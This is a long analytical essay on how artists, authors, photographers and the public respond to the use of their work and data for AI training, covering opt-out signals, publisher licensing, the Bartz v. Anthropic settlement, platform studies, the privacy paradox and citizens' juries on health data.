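Chen, Seiden and their colleagues studied pages that chatbots look up while answering, so their results don't show how companies treat refusals when they collect training data. But few website owners will know the difference. An artist who blocks GPTBot and then finds her biography in a chatbot's answer may reasonably conclude that the signal was useless.

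### What an opt-out rate can show

Suppose w is the share of owners who want to refuse, a the share of those whose site carries a refusal, and d the share of all other owners whose site carries one anyway. Then

opt-out rate = w × a + (1 − w) × d

Researchers observe only the rate. For the artists on Squarespace, d is close to zero because a site refuses only if its owner turns on the switch. A rate of 17% could therefore mean that 20% want to refuse and 85% of those manage it, or that everybody wants to and 17% manage it. The rate gives only a minimum for w of about 17%, much as the surveys with low response rates gave minimums.

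For the Czech shops on Shoptet, d may be large. Their rate of 60% could occur if every shopkeeper wanted to refuse or if none had thought about it, so it does not even give a minimum for the share who want to refuse. About 1% of Shoptet shops carry a line that permits every use, including training, and their owners evidently chose to depart from the default.

A missing opt-out signal is even harder to interpret. The site may belong to someone who is happy to contribute, has never heard of robots.txt, cannot edit it, or thinks crawlers will ignore it. Others may want to refuse but fear losing traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied publishers that had blocked AI crawlers, and according to the trade news site PPC Land, these lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A publisher that allows crawling to avoid such a loss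 has made a choice, but under a threat unrelated to the value of its articles. Longpre and colleagues explicitly decline to treat a missing restriction as consent. The artists' survey gives good reason for this, since most of those who had set no signal wanted one.

The signal also reflects the decision of whoever runs the site. Stack Exchange, whose users write its questions and answers, was among the companies that removed their restrictions on GPTBot and had a deal with OpenAI. The change to its robots.txt file may not have reflected a change in its users' wishes.

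Opt-out rates are more useful for comparing groups who face the same setting, such as the artists and the other Squarespace customers, or for following one group before and after an event such as a licensing deal. Finding out how many owners want to refuse requires making them answer. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, and Lawenda considers such a prompt the design that best ties a signal to an informed choice. But it would reach only the person who registers the domain, who may be a web designer working for a painter.

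## How creators responded to licence offers, a settlement and inclusion in a dataset

Publishers have asked thousands of authors to license their books for AI training, a court settlement has offered authors money for pirated copies, and a photography site has put its contributors' pictures into a training dataset without asking. Creators responded to these events outside any research study, and their decisions had real consequences for them. But only the publishers asked creators to agree to training, so the settlement and the dataset are weaker evidence about consent than their headline figures suggest.

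### Publishers that asked first

Cambridge University Press thought its existing contracts probably allowed it to license books for AI training, because they covered derivative uses. It still sent authors an addendum and did not license a book unless they signed. Ben Denne, its director of academic book publishing, explained in an interview, Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), that nobody who signed the original contracts knew this technology was coming.

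The addendum gives authors 20% of the press's net revenue from AI licensing. When a developer pays one fee for many books, the press divides it among the titles. If a developer paid 5 million dollars for 10,000 books, each book would bring in 500 dollars and its author would receive 100. For search tools that can report which books they drew on, the press would divide the money according to use instead.

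Denne expected most training licences to run for two to five years. When a licence ended, the developer would have to destroy the training data. It could keep the models it had already built but would need a new licence to train more. He also called attribution a "red line". Developers would have to credit direct quotations and anything else that would count as plagiarism if a person did it. Some companies had told the press that this was impossible.

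These were the press's aims in March 2025, before it had any deal to show. It has since licensed a subset of its publications, but Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Generative AI* names neither the customer nor the price. Authors who signed early therefore agreed to a percentage of an unknown sum from an unknown buyer. Their signatures are better evidence that they trusted their publisher than of what price they would accept for their work.

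#### How many agreed

Cambridge University Press had contacted some 17,000 authors by January 2025 and more than 40,000 by later that year. Both times it reported that a majority had opted in, but it gave no percentage. Its managing director, Mandy Hill, said that only a small minority had declined, according to UKSG's *CUP asks authors for AI permission*.

The press's two statements are consistent with very different results. To take invented figures, 55% could have agreed, 5% declined and 40% never answered, or 85% could have agreed, 5% declined and 10% never answered. Denne had the impression that some authors were waiting to see what the technology was for, and the press planned to let them opt in later.

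Even the lower figure would be a high level of agreement. It does not contradict the surveys in which authors overwhelmingly wanted developers to ask first, because Cambridge did ask. Its authors are also academics, who often care more about readers and citations than royalties, so novelists might well respond differently.

The press needs all of a book's contracted authors to sign, and Denne said that a sizable number of books were stuck because some had signed and others had not. This is likely even when most authors agree. If 70% of authors sign, and co-authors decide independently, all three authors of a book will sign in only 34% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Real co-authors probably talk to each other, which would raise the figure. For edited volumes, the press asks only the editor, whose answer also covers the chapter authors, so nobody knows what they would have said.

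Hill called asking authors a "huge extra investment". *The Third Option* (2026), an article on scholarly publishing, warns that campaigns to ask authors about older work are costly and their uptake uncertain, and proposes asking authors once a journal has accepted their article. Cambridge now includes an AI clause in its contracts for new books and removes it if the author objects. Authors who ignore the press's email about an old book are therefore excluded, while those who ignore the clause in a new contract are included. If the press published the share of authors included under each approach, readers could see how much the default matters among fairly similar people.

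#### A fixed fee and an unpaid switch

HarperCollins also left the decision to its authors, but it offered a fixed fee, of which the author's half was 2,500 dollars a title. A Cambridge author would receive that much only if the press earned 12,500 dollars from her book. HarperCollins does not appear to have published how many authors accepted. That figure would give some indication of what authors think a book is worth, and it would be useful because a fixed fee is closer than a royalty to the priced offers in the experiments.

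According to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, creators can let other companies train on their videos by turning on a setting that is off by default. They choose companies from a list or allow any company, and they can change their minds at any time. YouTube does not arrange payment, and it warns that it cannot control what the companies do. Every other rights holder in a video must also allow the company, so a label that owns the background music can block training on the whole video.

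YouTube gives no uptake figure, but a researcher could estimate one by checking a random sample of videos, since anyone can look up a video's permission status through YouTube's public data interface. As with the Squarespace switch, the creators who had turned the permission on would be more informative than those who had not, especially as they would be contributing for free.

### Claiming money for pirated books

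Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle the piracy claim in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, or about 3,000 dollars for each of 482,460 books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. By then, rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%.

The settlement does not show that nine in ten authors accepted AI training for 3,000 dollars. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that Judge William Alsup, Martínez-Olguín's predecessor in the case, had certified the class, the group of people whom the suit represents, only for the piracy claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), class members gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying of their books but kept every claim about its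 conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards and about what its models produce. Anthropic also told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on the two pirate collections, so on its account the money does not pay for training those models.

The options open to rights holders explain why so many claimed. They could file a claim, opt out and keep the right to sue, or do nothing. Those who did nothing lost the right to sue over the piracy, as claimants did, and risked getting no money. Filing was therefore better than doing nothing for everyone, including a novelist who would never let any company train on her books.

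Some class members tried to set conditions by asking the judge for licensing schemes, credit to sources in Anthropic's outputs, the deletion of models, or an end to training on scanned books. She ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. The court received only 54 objections and comments, many about money or the list of eligible books. These submissions are evidence that some authors wanted such conditions, but they can't show how many.

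#### Who filed the claims

The judge called the class's response "overwhelmingly favorable". The 91.3% claim rate supports this for the books, but much less clearly for the people. A book counts as claimed if any one of its rights holders filed, according to Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), so a publisher's claim is enough, whatever the author did. Publishers hold rights to many books, and Bloomsbury alone has 14,087 on the list, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*.

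Reuters' *Thousands of authors seek share of Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) put the number of claimants at nearly 120,000. The court order says that notices reached about 506,000 potential class members, which allows a rough comparison:

| Response | Books | People and firms |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 440,490 (91.3%) | nearly 120,000 (about 24%) |
| Opted out | 1,802 (0.4%) | 350 (0.07%) |
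| Neither | about 40,000 (8%) | about 386,000 (76%) |

The 24% is probably too low. The notices went to everyone who might own rights in a book, and some of them surely owned none. Authors whose publisher had filed also had less reason to file, because they will still receive their share, according to the Authors Guild. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026) says the share of rights holders who responded is likely to be smaller than the share of books.

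Even allowing for this, many people did not answer a notice about a payment of up to 3,000 dollars per book, so silence elsewhere may not mean objection. A Cambridge author who never replied to an email about an uncertain royalty may have no objection to AI. The share of books claimed also depended on when it was measured. On 19 March 2026, 11 days before the deadline, rights holders had claimed only about 55% of the books. The Authors Guild had been pressing authors to file, and most of the remaining claims came in at the very end.

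The 350 opt-outs don't measure opposition to AI training either. People who opted out kept the right to sue for damages, which can reach 150,000 dollars per work, and Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who had opted out filed lawsuits. Others may have missed the chance to opt out. Laura Esquivel, the Mexican author of *Como agua para chocolate*, said that no notice reached her until three weeks after the deadline, and that there was none in Spanish. The judge let Esquivel opt out late but rejected other objectors' argument that the notice had steered people towards claiming.

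The claims show that rights holders preferred about 3,000 dollars to nothing, and that very few thought a lawsuit of their own would be worth more. Many of the authors will get much less than that, because the default split gives half to the publisher. One author told the court that Elsevier had proposed to keep 88% of the payment for his book.

### Photographers who found their pictures in a dataset

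In August 2020 the photography site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photos that anyone could use to train AI, including commercially. Unsplash did not ask its contributors about AI or pay them. The dataset contained keywords and other descriptions, and users could easily download the photos too. Contributors could not opt out, though they could delete their photos or their accounts. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, studied how contributors reacted.

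The photographers had already agreed to a licence that let anybody use their pictures for free, even commercially, so the dataset formally needed little further permission. If they objected anyway, they did not think their permission for "any use" included this one. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity would predict this kind of objection.

#### The comparison group

Unsplash had picked the photos with a database query that asked for nature pictures its editors had featured and stopped at 25,000. The query specified no order, so the choice among eligible photos was close to arbitrary, apart from a slight preference for those that the labelling software was surest showed nature. Peukert and colleagues compared the 8,298 contributors with at least one photo in the dataset with 3,754 others who had eligible photos but none in it. They then calculated

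effect = (change in uploads among those included) − (change among those left out)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the pandemic, cancels out of this calculation. Included contributors had been uploading about 2.9 photos a month. After the release, they uploaded 1.1 fewer a month relative to the comparison group, a fall of 38%.

The selection was nearly random for photos but not for people. Somebody with fifty eligible photos was much more likely to have one in the dataset than somebody with one, and the included contributors had uploaded about three times as many photos a month as the others. The method compares absolute changes, so this difference can produce a false effect. If uploads had fallen by 40% in both groups for reasons unrelated to AI, the included group would have dropped by about 1.2 photos a month and the comparison group by 0.4, and the calculation would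 give an effect of −0.8 where there was none.

Peukert and colleagues found that the gap between the groups had been stable for 18 months before the release, and a model based on proportional changes gave broadly similar results, although it was sensitive to the heaviest uploaders. Both findings are somewhat reassuring. However, the paper describes the fall in uploads as immediate and measures it from 25 June 2020, when Unsplash created the dataset. The company did not announce the dataset until 6 August, and photographers can't have been reacting to it before they heard of it. Uploads probably did fall because of the release, but I would not rely on the exact figure of 38%.

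Contributors with several photos in the dataset cut their uploads by 45%, while those with one photo cut theirs by 22%. The fall grew after August 2022, when image generators became widely available. People with professional equipment and those who advertised themselves for hire also cut back more. These patterns suggest that photographers worried about their income, although the contributors with several photos in the dataset had been the heaviest uploaders.

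#### Departures and variety

Few contributors left the site. In May 2023, 96.2% of comparison accounts still had photos there. The rate was about 0.8 percentage points lower among contributors whose photos were in the dataset, which amounts to 60 or 70 extra departures. One sentence in the paper gives a higher rate for included contributors, but it conflicts with the estimates. Photos in the dataset were slightly more likely than others to remain online. Deleting them would not have removed the copies developers had already downloaded, so photographers had more to gain by withholding new work.

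To measure variety, Peukert and colleagues converted each photo's keywords into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words, and compared new uploads with photos from before June 2019. New photos from the included group became about 5% more similar to the old ones than those from the comparison group. Individual photographers hardly changed what they photographed. The difference came from who was still uploading, so a model trained on the later photos would learn from a narrower set of people.

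Among the 1,084 people whose Instagram accounts the team could follow, the included contributors did not post less there. They were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a later programme that pays photographers and forbids AI training on their pictures. They may have preferred payment combined with a ban, but Unsplash decides whom to accept, and these photographers were already more prolific. On its own, the fall in uploads shows an objection to the release, but not which condition, such as a fee or a chance to refuse, would have removed it.

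### Artists on DeviantArt

DeviantArt, a large site where artists show and sell their work, launched its own image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022 and by default made every artwork on the site available for AI training. After protests, it changed the default two days later. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed several thousand artists whom the site had featured, excluding the 11% who used AI themselves. Digital artists, who draw with programs such as Photoshop, then posted 21% fewer works a month than makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts.

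Unlike in the Unsplash study, both groups were in the training data, because DeviantArt had included everybody's pictures. The craft artists differed from the digital artists mainly in how easily a generator could imitate or replace their work, so the 21% measures the effect of that threat more than objection to inclusion itself. Other generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, had also reached the public in the preceding months, and they threatened digital artists wherever those artists posted.

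Lin again uses Instagram to address this problem. Among 1,467 artists who used both sites, digital artists posted less on DeviantArt but not on Instagram, so they had evidently not stopped making art. They also did not seem to withhold their best work from DeviantArt. Works posted on both sites had always attracted more likes on Instagram than works posted only there, and the gap did not change after DreamUp arrived.

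Instagram offered the artists little legal protection, since its terms of service also give the company a broad, royalty-free licence to what people post. The artists were avoiding a site that had just done something they disliked, so their behaviour is better evidence of anger or distrust towards DeviantArt, and perhaps a fear of imitation, than of a general refusal to let machines learn from public work.

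The distrust also seems to have lasted longer than its cause. DeviantArt's original default lasted two days, but Lin's estimate covers more than a year of reduced posting. Lin also cites a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose of LOFTER, another art platform, where artists posted 40% to 50% less after the site introduced an image generator and did not return to their old level after the site removed it.

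## Why stated and revealed preferences differ

Almost all the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed wanted to keep AI crawlers off their websites, but only 17% of the artists they found on Squarespace had turned on the setting to block them. Most ChatGPT users call their conversations sensitive, and nearly half discuss their health in them. Authors demand consent and payment, and most of those Cambridge University Press approached agreed to license their books. These pairs have different causes, and the third contains no conflict, though people often cite such pairs as proof that contributors do not mean what they say.

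### Artists who left the switch off

Hypothetical bias would be the simplest explanation, since people can tell a researcher they want a blocking tool without having to use one. Economists measure this bias by comparing what people say they would pay with what they pay in a real sale. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed 50 papers and found that stated payments were on average 3.2 times the actual ones. The ratio ranged from 0.7 to 11.8, so a few extreme studies raise the average, and in some studies people paid more than they had said they would.

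Contributors are usually sellers, though, and sellers seem to exaggerate less than buyers. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) collects 86 results from 21 studies of the lowest payment people would take. Most showed no hypothetical bias, or less than studies of buyers usually do, and the impression that sellers exaggerate wildly seems to come from a single study. Penn and Hu then asked people their lowest price for a container of honey, some for real and some hypothetically, and found no significant difference. Honey has a familiar price, so the result may not carry over to things that don't, such as a novel used as training data.

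Conjoint surveys do not remove the bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, compared methods across 77 studies and found that indirect ones, which infer a price from choices, overstated real payments more than asking for the price outright did. Marketing researchers had assumed that indirect methods were more accurate.

These ratios compare sums of money, so they can't be converted into a share of artists who would block crawlers. The artists' reported actions are more useful evidence. Of the 203 surveyed, 169 said they had already done something about AI, and 71% of those used Glaze, which takes more work than using a switch. Pressure to give answers their peers approve of may have raised all these figures, because the survey spread through artists' own networks. Still, artists would find it harder to exaggerate their use of a particular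 program than their wishes.

Lack of information explains much more, since most of the artists had never heard of robots.txt. Udemy, a site for online courses, gave its teachers a fixed period to opt out of AI training, but many heard of it only after it had ended, according to *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, a paper that argues against such schemes. Even people who know about a choice may lack the skill or patience to make it. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) cites a survey in which only 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out, and an experiment in which people quickly gave up protective technology once it took extra effort.

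Whether an artist's website carries a refusal can also depend entirely on the company that hosts it. Carbonmade writes a refusal into every site it hosts, ArtStation writes none, and neither lets the artist change this. Among sites belonging to members of the same two associations, the refusal rates are therefore 100% at Carbonmade and 0% at ArtStation, but these rates don't measure how the artists feel.

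Squarespace lets artists decide, but the setting is off by default. Most people leave such a setting alone because changing it takes effort, because they take the default as a recommendation, or because giving up what they already have feels like a loss. In a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, summarised by Columbia Business School, people chose an option about 27% more often on average when it was preselected, though the size of the effect varied a great deal between studies.

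Surveys can miss the default effect altogether. In *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,734 people in the United States and Europe how willing they would be to use an imaginary AI app that reads its user's email. Some were told that the app would be on automatically, others that they would have to activate it. Willingness differed between the two groups by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, while storing the data in the EU instead of Hong Kong raised it by 8 to 11 points. But defaults get much of their effect from people who do nothing, and every participant in the survey had to give an answer.

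### Sensitive conversations

Tran and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, while 47% said they had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35% said they had discussed their finances. At least 29% (82 + 47 − 100) both rated the conversations as sensitive and said they had discussed health or wellness. They describe this as a stark disconnect between concern and behaviour.

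Telling a chatbot something private and objecting to some later uses of it is not much of a contradiction, because on Nissenbaum's account each flow of information has to be judged separately. Someone can want advice about a rash and still object if the company passes the conversation to an insurer. The surveyed users made a similar distinction. On a scale of 0 to 100, their average willingness to give a chatbot access to their data in return for more personal answers was 63 for chat history and 17 for email. The researchers relied on survey answers and did not look at anyone's chats.

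Some users may have given up on privacy. On average, users rated the statement that their chats would stay private at 40 out of 100, and people who expect a leak whatever they do have little reason to limit what they share. Solove considers such resignation rational because nobody can keep track of what thousands of organisations will do with their data over the years.

Resigned and indifferent people both do nothing to protect their data, so their behavior doesn't show which they are. If they were offered a private mode at the same price and quality, a resigned user would probably take it, unless she distrusted that too, while an indifferent one would not bother. Distrust does not always lead to resignation. Most artists who were new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would obey it, but 47% of all the artists surveyed were interested in using it or already did.

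### Authors who agree when asked

Cambridge asked its authors first and offered them a share of the revenue, which is roughly what authors had demanded in surveys. Respondents would have contradicted their survey answers only by accepting training without being asked or paid, which Cambridge never proposed.

An author can insist that developers ask permission and still grant it every time, so the apparent conflict comes from reading "developers must ask me" as "I would refuse". The surveys were about a rule for all developers and all books, while Cambridge's letter concerned one author's book, a publisher she knew and terms she could read.

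The respondents and the Cambridge authors were also different people, so comparing them cannot show that anyone changed their mind. The comparison does suggest that many authors who demand consent are not just politely refusing. Even though most authors say yes, a developer should still ask, because skipping the question would override those who decline and deny the others the request they wanted.

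### The privacy paradox

Since a 2007 article on the subject, researchers have called the gap between people's concern for privacy and their willingness to give data away the "privacy paradox". Solove describes a typical case, a German experiment in which people could buy a DVD from either of two shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Three quarters of the buyers said they had a very strong interest in data protection, and nearly all of them chose the cheaper shop.

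Some commentators think people's behaviour shows what privacy is really worth to them. The law professor James Cooper argues that surveys show only that privacy, like most things, has some value, while a regulator needs to know what people would give up for it. He therefore wants the US Federal Trade Commission to pursue fewer privacy cases. His point is a strong objection to the surveys of authors, in which respondents could demand every condition at once without giving anything up. But his argument holds only if people know what they are choosing between, and most of the artists did not.

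Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, replies that a choice made in one context does not show how much a person values privacy in general. The DVD buyers gave a few facts to shops bound by European data protection law, and probably thought that little could go wrong. Their choice was a judgment about that risk, so it doesn't show what they would tell a different recipient. A person may also care about having the choice, or about other people having it, and still give her own data away.

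Solove's logic is right, but the DVD experiment supports it less well than he suggests. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) points out that even when both shops charged the same price, buyers did not prefer the one that asked for less information. They seem hardly to have minded telling a shop their income. Solove's reply also works only when the statement is more general than the choice. If an illustrator says she would refuse a certain company's licence at 100 dollars but accepts it a week later on the same terms, either her answer was wrong or she changed her mind.

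Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues instead that people take the certain benefit now because they cannot tell what will happen to their data, even though they still care about the risk. He offered 357 people a choice between a 7-dollar Starbucks voucher, if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, and a 5-dollar voucher with no publication. They could decide at once or a week later, after an email with more details about the website. All the vouchers arrived at the same time.

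| Cost of each option | Chose to wait |
|---|---|
| Waiting and deciding at once cost the same | 22% |
| Waiting cost a dollar | 14% |
| Deciding at once cost a dollar | 61% |

Cofone reasons that people who fear temptation would pay to commit early, while people who lack information would pay to keep their options open. He takes the jump to 61% as a sign that participants wanted flexibility. But waiting then paid a dollar more, which is reason enough to wait, and 39% of that group gave up the dollar to get the decision over with. A fairer comparison is between the 14% who paid to wait and the 10% who paid to commit to the private voucher. With about 120 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore only weakly supports his explanation, though not knowing what happens to the data clearly matters elsewhere. Many people who refused to sell their X archives,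 for example, wanted to know who would use them.

### Preferences formed on the spot

Cooper's argument assumes that people already have a preference, which their choices then reveal. Many psychologists and economists think that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question presents. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people received either an anonymous 10-dollar gift card or a trackable 12-dollar card, and could swap it for the other. Both groups tended to keep the card they had.

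*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the gap between stated and revealed preferences by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. When tracking is the default, privacy is a gain that people must buy, and few do, but when privacy is the default, they want compensation for losing it. The theory predicts much less disclosure under opt-in than under opt-out, all else equal. It also fits a study cited by Solove, in which people would pay 5 dollars a month for privacy but demanded 80 to give it up.

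Loss aversion can't fully explain these choices, because the order of the options mattered even for people who started with neither card. When the anonymous card was listed first, 57.8% chose the trackable one, and when the trackable card was listed first, 73.3% did, a difference of about 15 points. Still, a majority chose the trackable card and its extra two dollars in both cases, so people were not answering at random.

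People may disclose more when they are offered control over their information. In an experiment by Laura Brandimarte and her colleagues, participants disclosed more sensitive information about themselves when they could decide which of their survey answers would be published. A detailed consent panel might similarly make contributors feel safe and therefore more likely to agree, whether or not the developer keeps to the terms.

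If contributors form their preferences partly while answering, then any single survey, auction or opt-out rate measures both the preference and the effect of the format. Researchers can vary the format and publish the range of results. A developer writing an actual offer should test it in the form contributors will see. Findings that hold across methods deserve the most trust. One is the dislike of secret use, which appears in interviews, vignettes about chat logs, choices about health data and the photographers' uploads. No price for a training licence has similar support across methods.

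### A test for reading a gap

A difference between what people say and what they do is evidence about their sincerity only if little else differs. Five conditions cover most of the causes above:

- The same people answer the question and face the choice.
- Both concern the same use, by the same company, on the same terms.
- People know as much when they choose as when they answered.
- Nothing is preselected, and everyone has to pick an option.
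- People can reverse the choice, so that those who are unsure need not refuse, or put it off, just to be safe.

All three pairs fail on several of these:

| Condition | Artists and crawlers | ChatGPT users and health | Authors and licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people | No | Yes | No |
| Same use | Yes | No, seeking advice differs from passing on the chats | No, a general rule against one offer |
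| Same information | No, the survey explained the tool better | Unclear | No, the offer gave details |
| Neutral default | No, blocking starts switched off | No setting to compare | No, silence meant exclusion |
| Reversible choice | Yes, for future visits | Doubtful | Partly, authors could join later |

A portfolio site could meet the conditions at little cost. It could ask 1,000 artists whether they would license their pictures to a named developer for 50 dollars, then make them that offer a month later, with identical buttons for accepting and declining. The artists could change their answer until training starts. After that, a change would apply only to future models, so even a good version of this test would not fully meet the last condition.

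Suppose 700 of the artists said they would refuse and only 400 did. Defaults, ignorance and differences between samples could not explain the difference of 300. The remaining explanations would be hypothetical bias, social pressure and a change of mind, all of which are reasons to trust the later choice over the earlier answer. But if an artist's employer or publisher can see which button she presses, she may be under more pressure when she chooses than when she answers an anonymous survey. The developer should then give the survey more weight.

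## Citizens' juries and deliberative polls

Many people have no settled view on AI training when researchers ask about it, and their answers depend partly on how the question is presented. Citizens' juries and deliberative polls give people information, time and a chance to debate with others before they answer. A citizens' jury is a small, diverse group of citizens who hear evidence over several days and write recommendations with reasons. In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers the same questions before and after receiving balanced information and discussing it in small groups.

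The juries and polls on data use have mostly dealt with health records and chatbots. After discussion, most participants accepted uses that served the public, as long as people knew about them and could refuse. They became more hostile to secret uses and to uses that mainly made money.

### Inside a citizens' jury

*Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two juries in Greater Manchester. Jurors considered whether a body of Britain's National Health Service should link patients' records from family doctors and hospitals, with names removed, for research and other purposes besides treatment. They also had to say who should get access. The organisers followed the manual of the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the citizens' jury method, and spent nine months preparing the question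 and its options.

The organisers recruited jurors through advertisements, mostly on a job website, and 355 eligible people applied for two juries of 18. Each jury had to match England's adults in gender, age, ethnicity and education. The organisers also set a quota for attitudes, based on a national survey that asked people to weigh privacy against the benefits of sharing data, because a demographically representative jury could still have favoured privacy far more than the public does. One person left each jury after the first day, leaving 17 on each.

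Other organisers start by inviting people at random. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a national jury for which a specialist agency posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households. Only 109 eligible people replied, and an algorithm drew the jurors from them at random, within quotas.

The Manchester juries then heard five witnesses. A family doctor and an official from the data protection regulator, both instructed to keep to the facts, explained the records and the law. A researcher argued for wider use, a privacy campaigner argued for more control by patients, and an ethicist gave arguments on both sides. An independent panel reviewed the choice of witnesses, the questionnaires and the neutral witnesses' slides, and some of the material changed as a result. In Australia, four experts recorded talks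 and checked each other's drafts.

Discussion took up more than half of the three days in Manchester. Jurors suggested reasons for and against each option, and each juror divided three votes among the reasons, giving no more than two to any one. A facilitator wrote the report on a screen in front of the jurors and edited it until they accepted it. The Australian jury adopted a recommendation only if at least 24 members supported it.

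A questionnaire can record that somebody opposes commercial access to medical records, but jurors also write down why, and what would change their minds. Because a recommendation needs wide support, a jury shows which terms people who started with different views can agree on, which a survey of separate individuals doesn't measure.

### Inside a deliberative poll

James Fishkin, who devised deliberative polling, directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. In October 2023, the lab worked with Meta to run a deliberative poll on chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the poll's steps.

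The polling firm YouGov questioned 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 said they would be interested in a discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, who would answer both questionnaires without joining a discussion. 1,545 people joined the discussions, and 1,108 people in the control group answered the second questionnaire.

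Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals, which an advisory committee had vetted. Over a weekend they discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had not spoken and moved each group through the agenda. The groups wrote questions for panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Then everyone answered the questionnaire again.

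The control group helps to separate the effect of the discussion from everything else that happened that month. If, hypothetically, support for a proposal rose by 15 points among participants and by 5 among the controls, the discussion would account for about 10 points. But only 39% of the people invited turned up, while 74% of the controls completed the second questionnaire, so the participants were probably keener than the controls.

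A deliberative poll gives percentages for a sample that has thought about the question, which a jury of 17 is too small to do. But poll participants can only rate the proposals they receive, whereas jurors write their own.

### Medical records and the companies that want them

At the end of the Manchester juries, 33 of the 34 jurors supported using the records for research and other purposes beyond treatment. Of these, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, six wanted an opt-in, and three would only have required the NHS to publish its plans.

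Eight of the ten jurors who had arrived in favour of an opt-in switched to an opt-out. The most persuasive argument was that an opt-out would leave more complete data and so lead to better research. This helps explain why creators in the British consultation rejected an opt-out, while patients on a jury chose one. A patient may one day benefit from a more complete medical database, but an illustrator gains little when a company trains its image generator on more drawings.

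Jurors also became more willing to give companies access. Support rose from 12 jurors to 22 for a drug company researching a disease with no treatment, but only from two to four for an insurance company that wanted to set its premiums accurately.

Two more juries, in Manchester and York, looked at commercial use in more detail. Their 36 jurors judged eight uses of anonymous NHS data over four days (Tully, Hassan and colleagues, 2019, *Commercial use of health data*). Four were planned by Connected Health Cities, a publicly funded programme, and four were invented examples of what companies might ask for. The table shows the four commercial uses and the planned use that lost the most support.

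| Who would use the data, and why | Jurors accepting before | Jurors accepting after |
|---|---|---|
| A software company, to teach a program to help diagnose sepsis | 13 | 30 |
| A drug company, to find which prescriptions work best for diabetes | 18 | 27 |
| University researchers, to help doctors find frail elderly patients | 30 | 22 |
| An app developer, to suggest fitness regimes | 7 | 2 |
| A chain of health clubs, to identify members at risk of a heart attack | 9 | 0 |

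Of these examples, the sepsis program is the closest to AI training, and it gained the most support. Jurors accepted that a company would profit because they expected the program to save lives. The health clubs asked only for totals, which reveal very little about any one patient, and still lost every supporter. The purpose evidently mattered more to jurors than the risk to privacy. Purpose had no detectable effect in the vignettes about chatbot logs, but those participants had no one to discuss the vignettes with.

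The frail patients' case shows that discussion does not always make people more accepting. Jurors had few complaints about the data, but they doubted that the NHS could afford to look after the patients it found, and some thought the extra attention would be intrusive.

### From medical records to AI

The Australian jury on AI in health care worked for 18 days, mostly online, and made 15 recommendations. Jurors wanted a national charter for health care AI, an independent body to manage it, and continual checks that the benefits outweigh the harms. Developers would have to tell the regulator what data they had trained on, and the data would have to represent Australia's population. One juror objected to making representative data compulsory, because specialised data might serve some minorities better.

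None of the 15 recommendations requires developers to ask patients before training on their records. Carter and colleagues asked the jurors when the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, so they thought as people who would be diagnosed. If the question had been about their own scans, they might well have discussed consent.

An Irish citizens' jury of 24 people on AI in healthcare met over 12 weeks from September to December 2024, in six online sessions and one weekend in person. Members voted on each recommendation on a scale from "love it" to "loathe it", and it passed if at least 80% could "live with it" or better. According to Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*, the 25 that passed included a regulator for AI in healthcare with legal powers, human oversight, and data security. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence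 in health sector* (2025) reports that the jurors based them on the belief that AI should always work alongside humans.

Other groups discussed data sharing itself:

- In British Columbia, 25 to 30 people deliberated for four days and reached 17 conclusions, according to International Journal of Population Data Science's *Citizens provide their views on the use of personal health data*. They wanted somebody to review each request for data, and they thought researchers should consider asking for consent before using genetic data.
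- Two juries of about 20 people, in Sydney and Melbourne in 2023, considered research on family doctors' records. *Placing conditions on sharing general practice data for research* reports that both supported it in principle and attached 24 and 19 recommendations respectively. Patients had to know about the research and be able to opt out, as International Journal of Population Data Science (2025) summarises the result.
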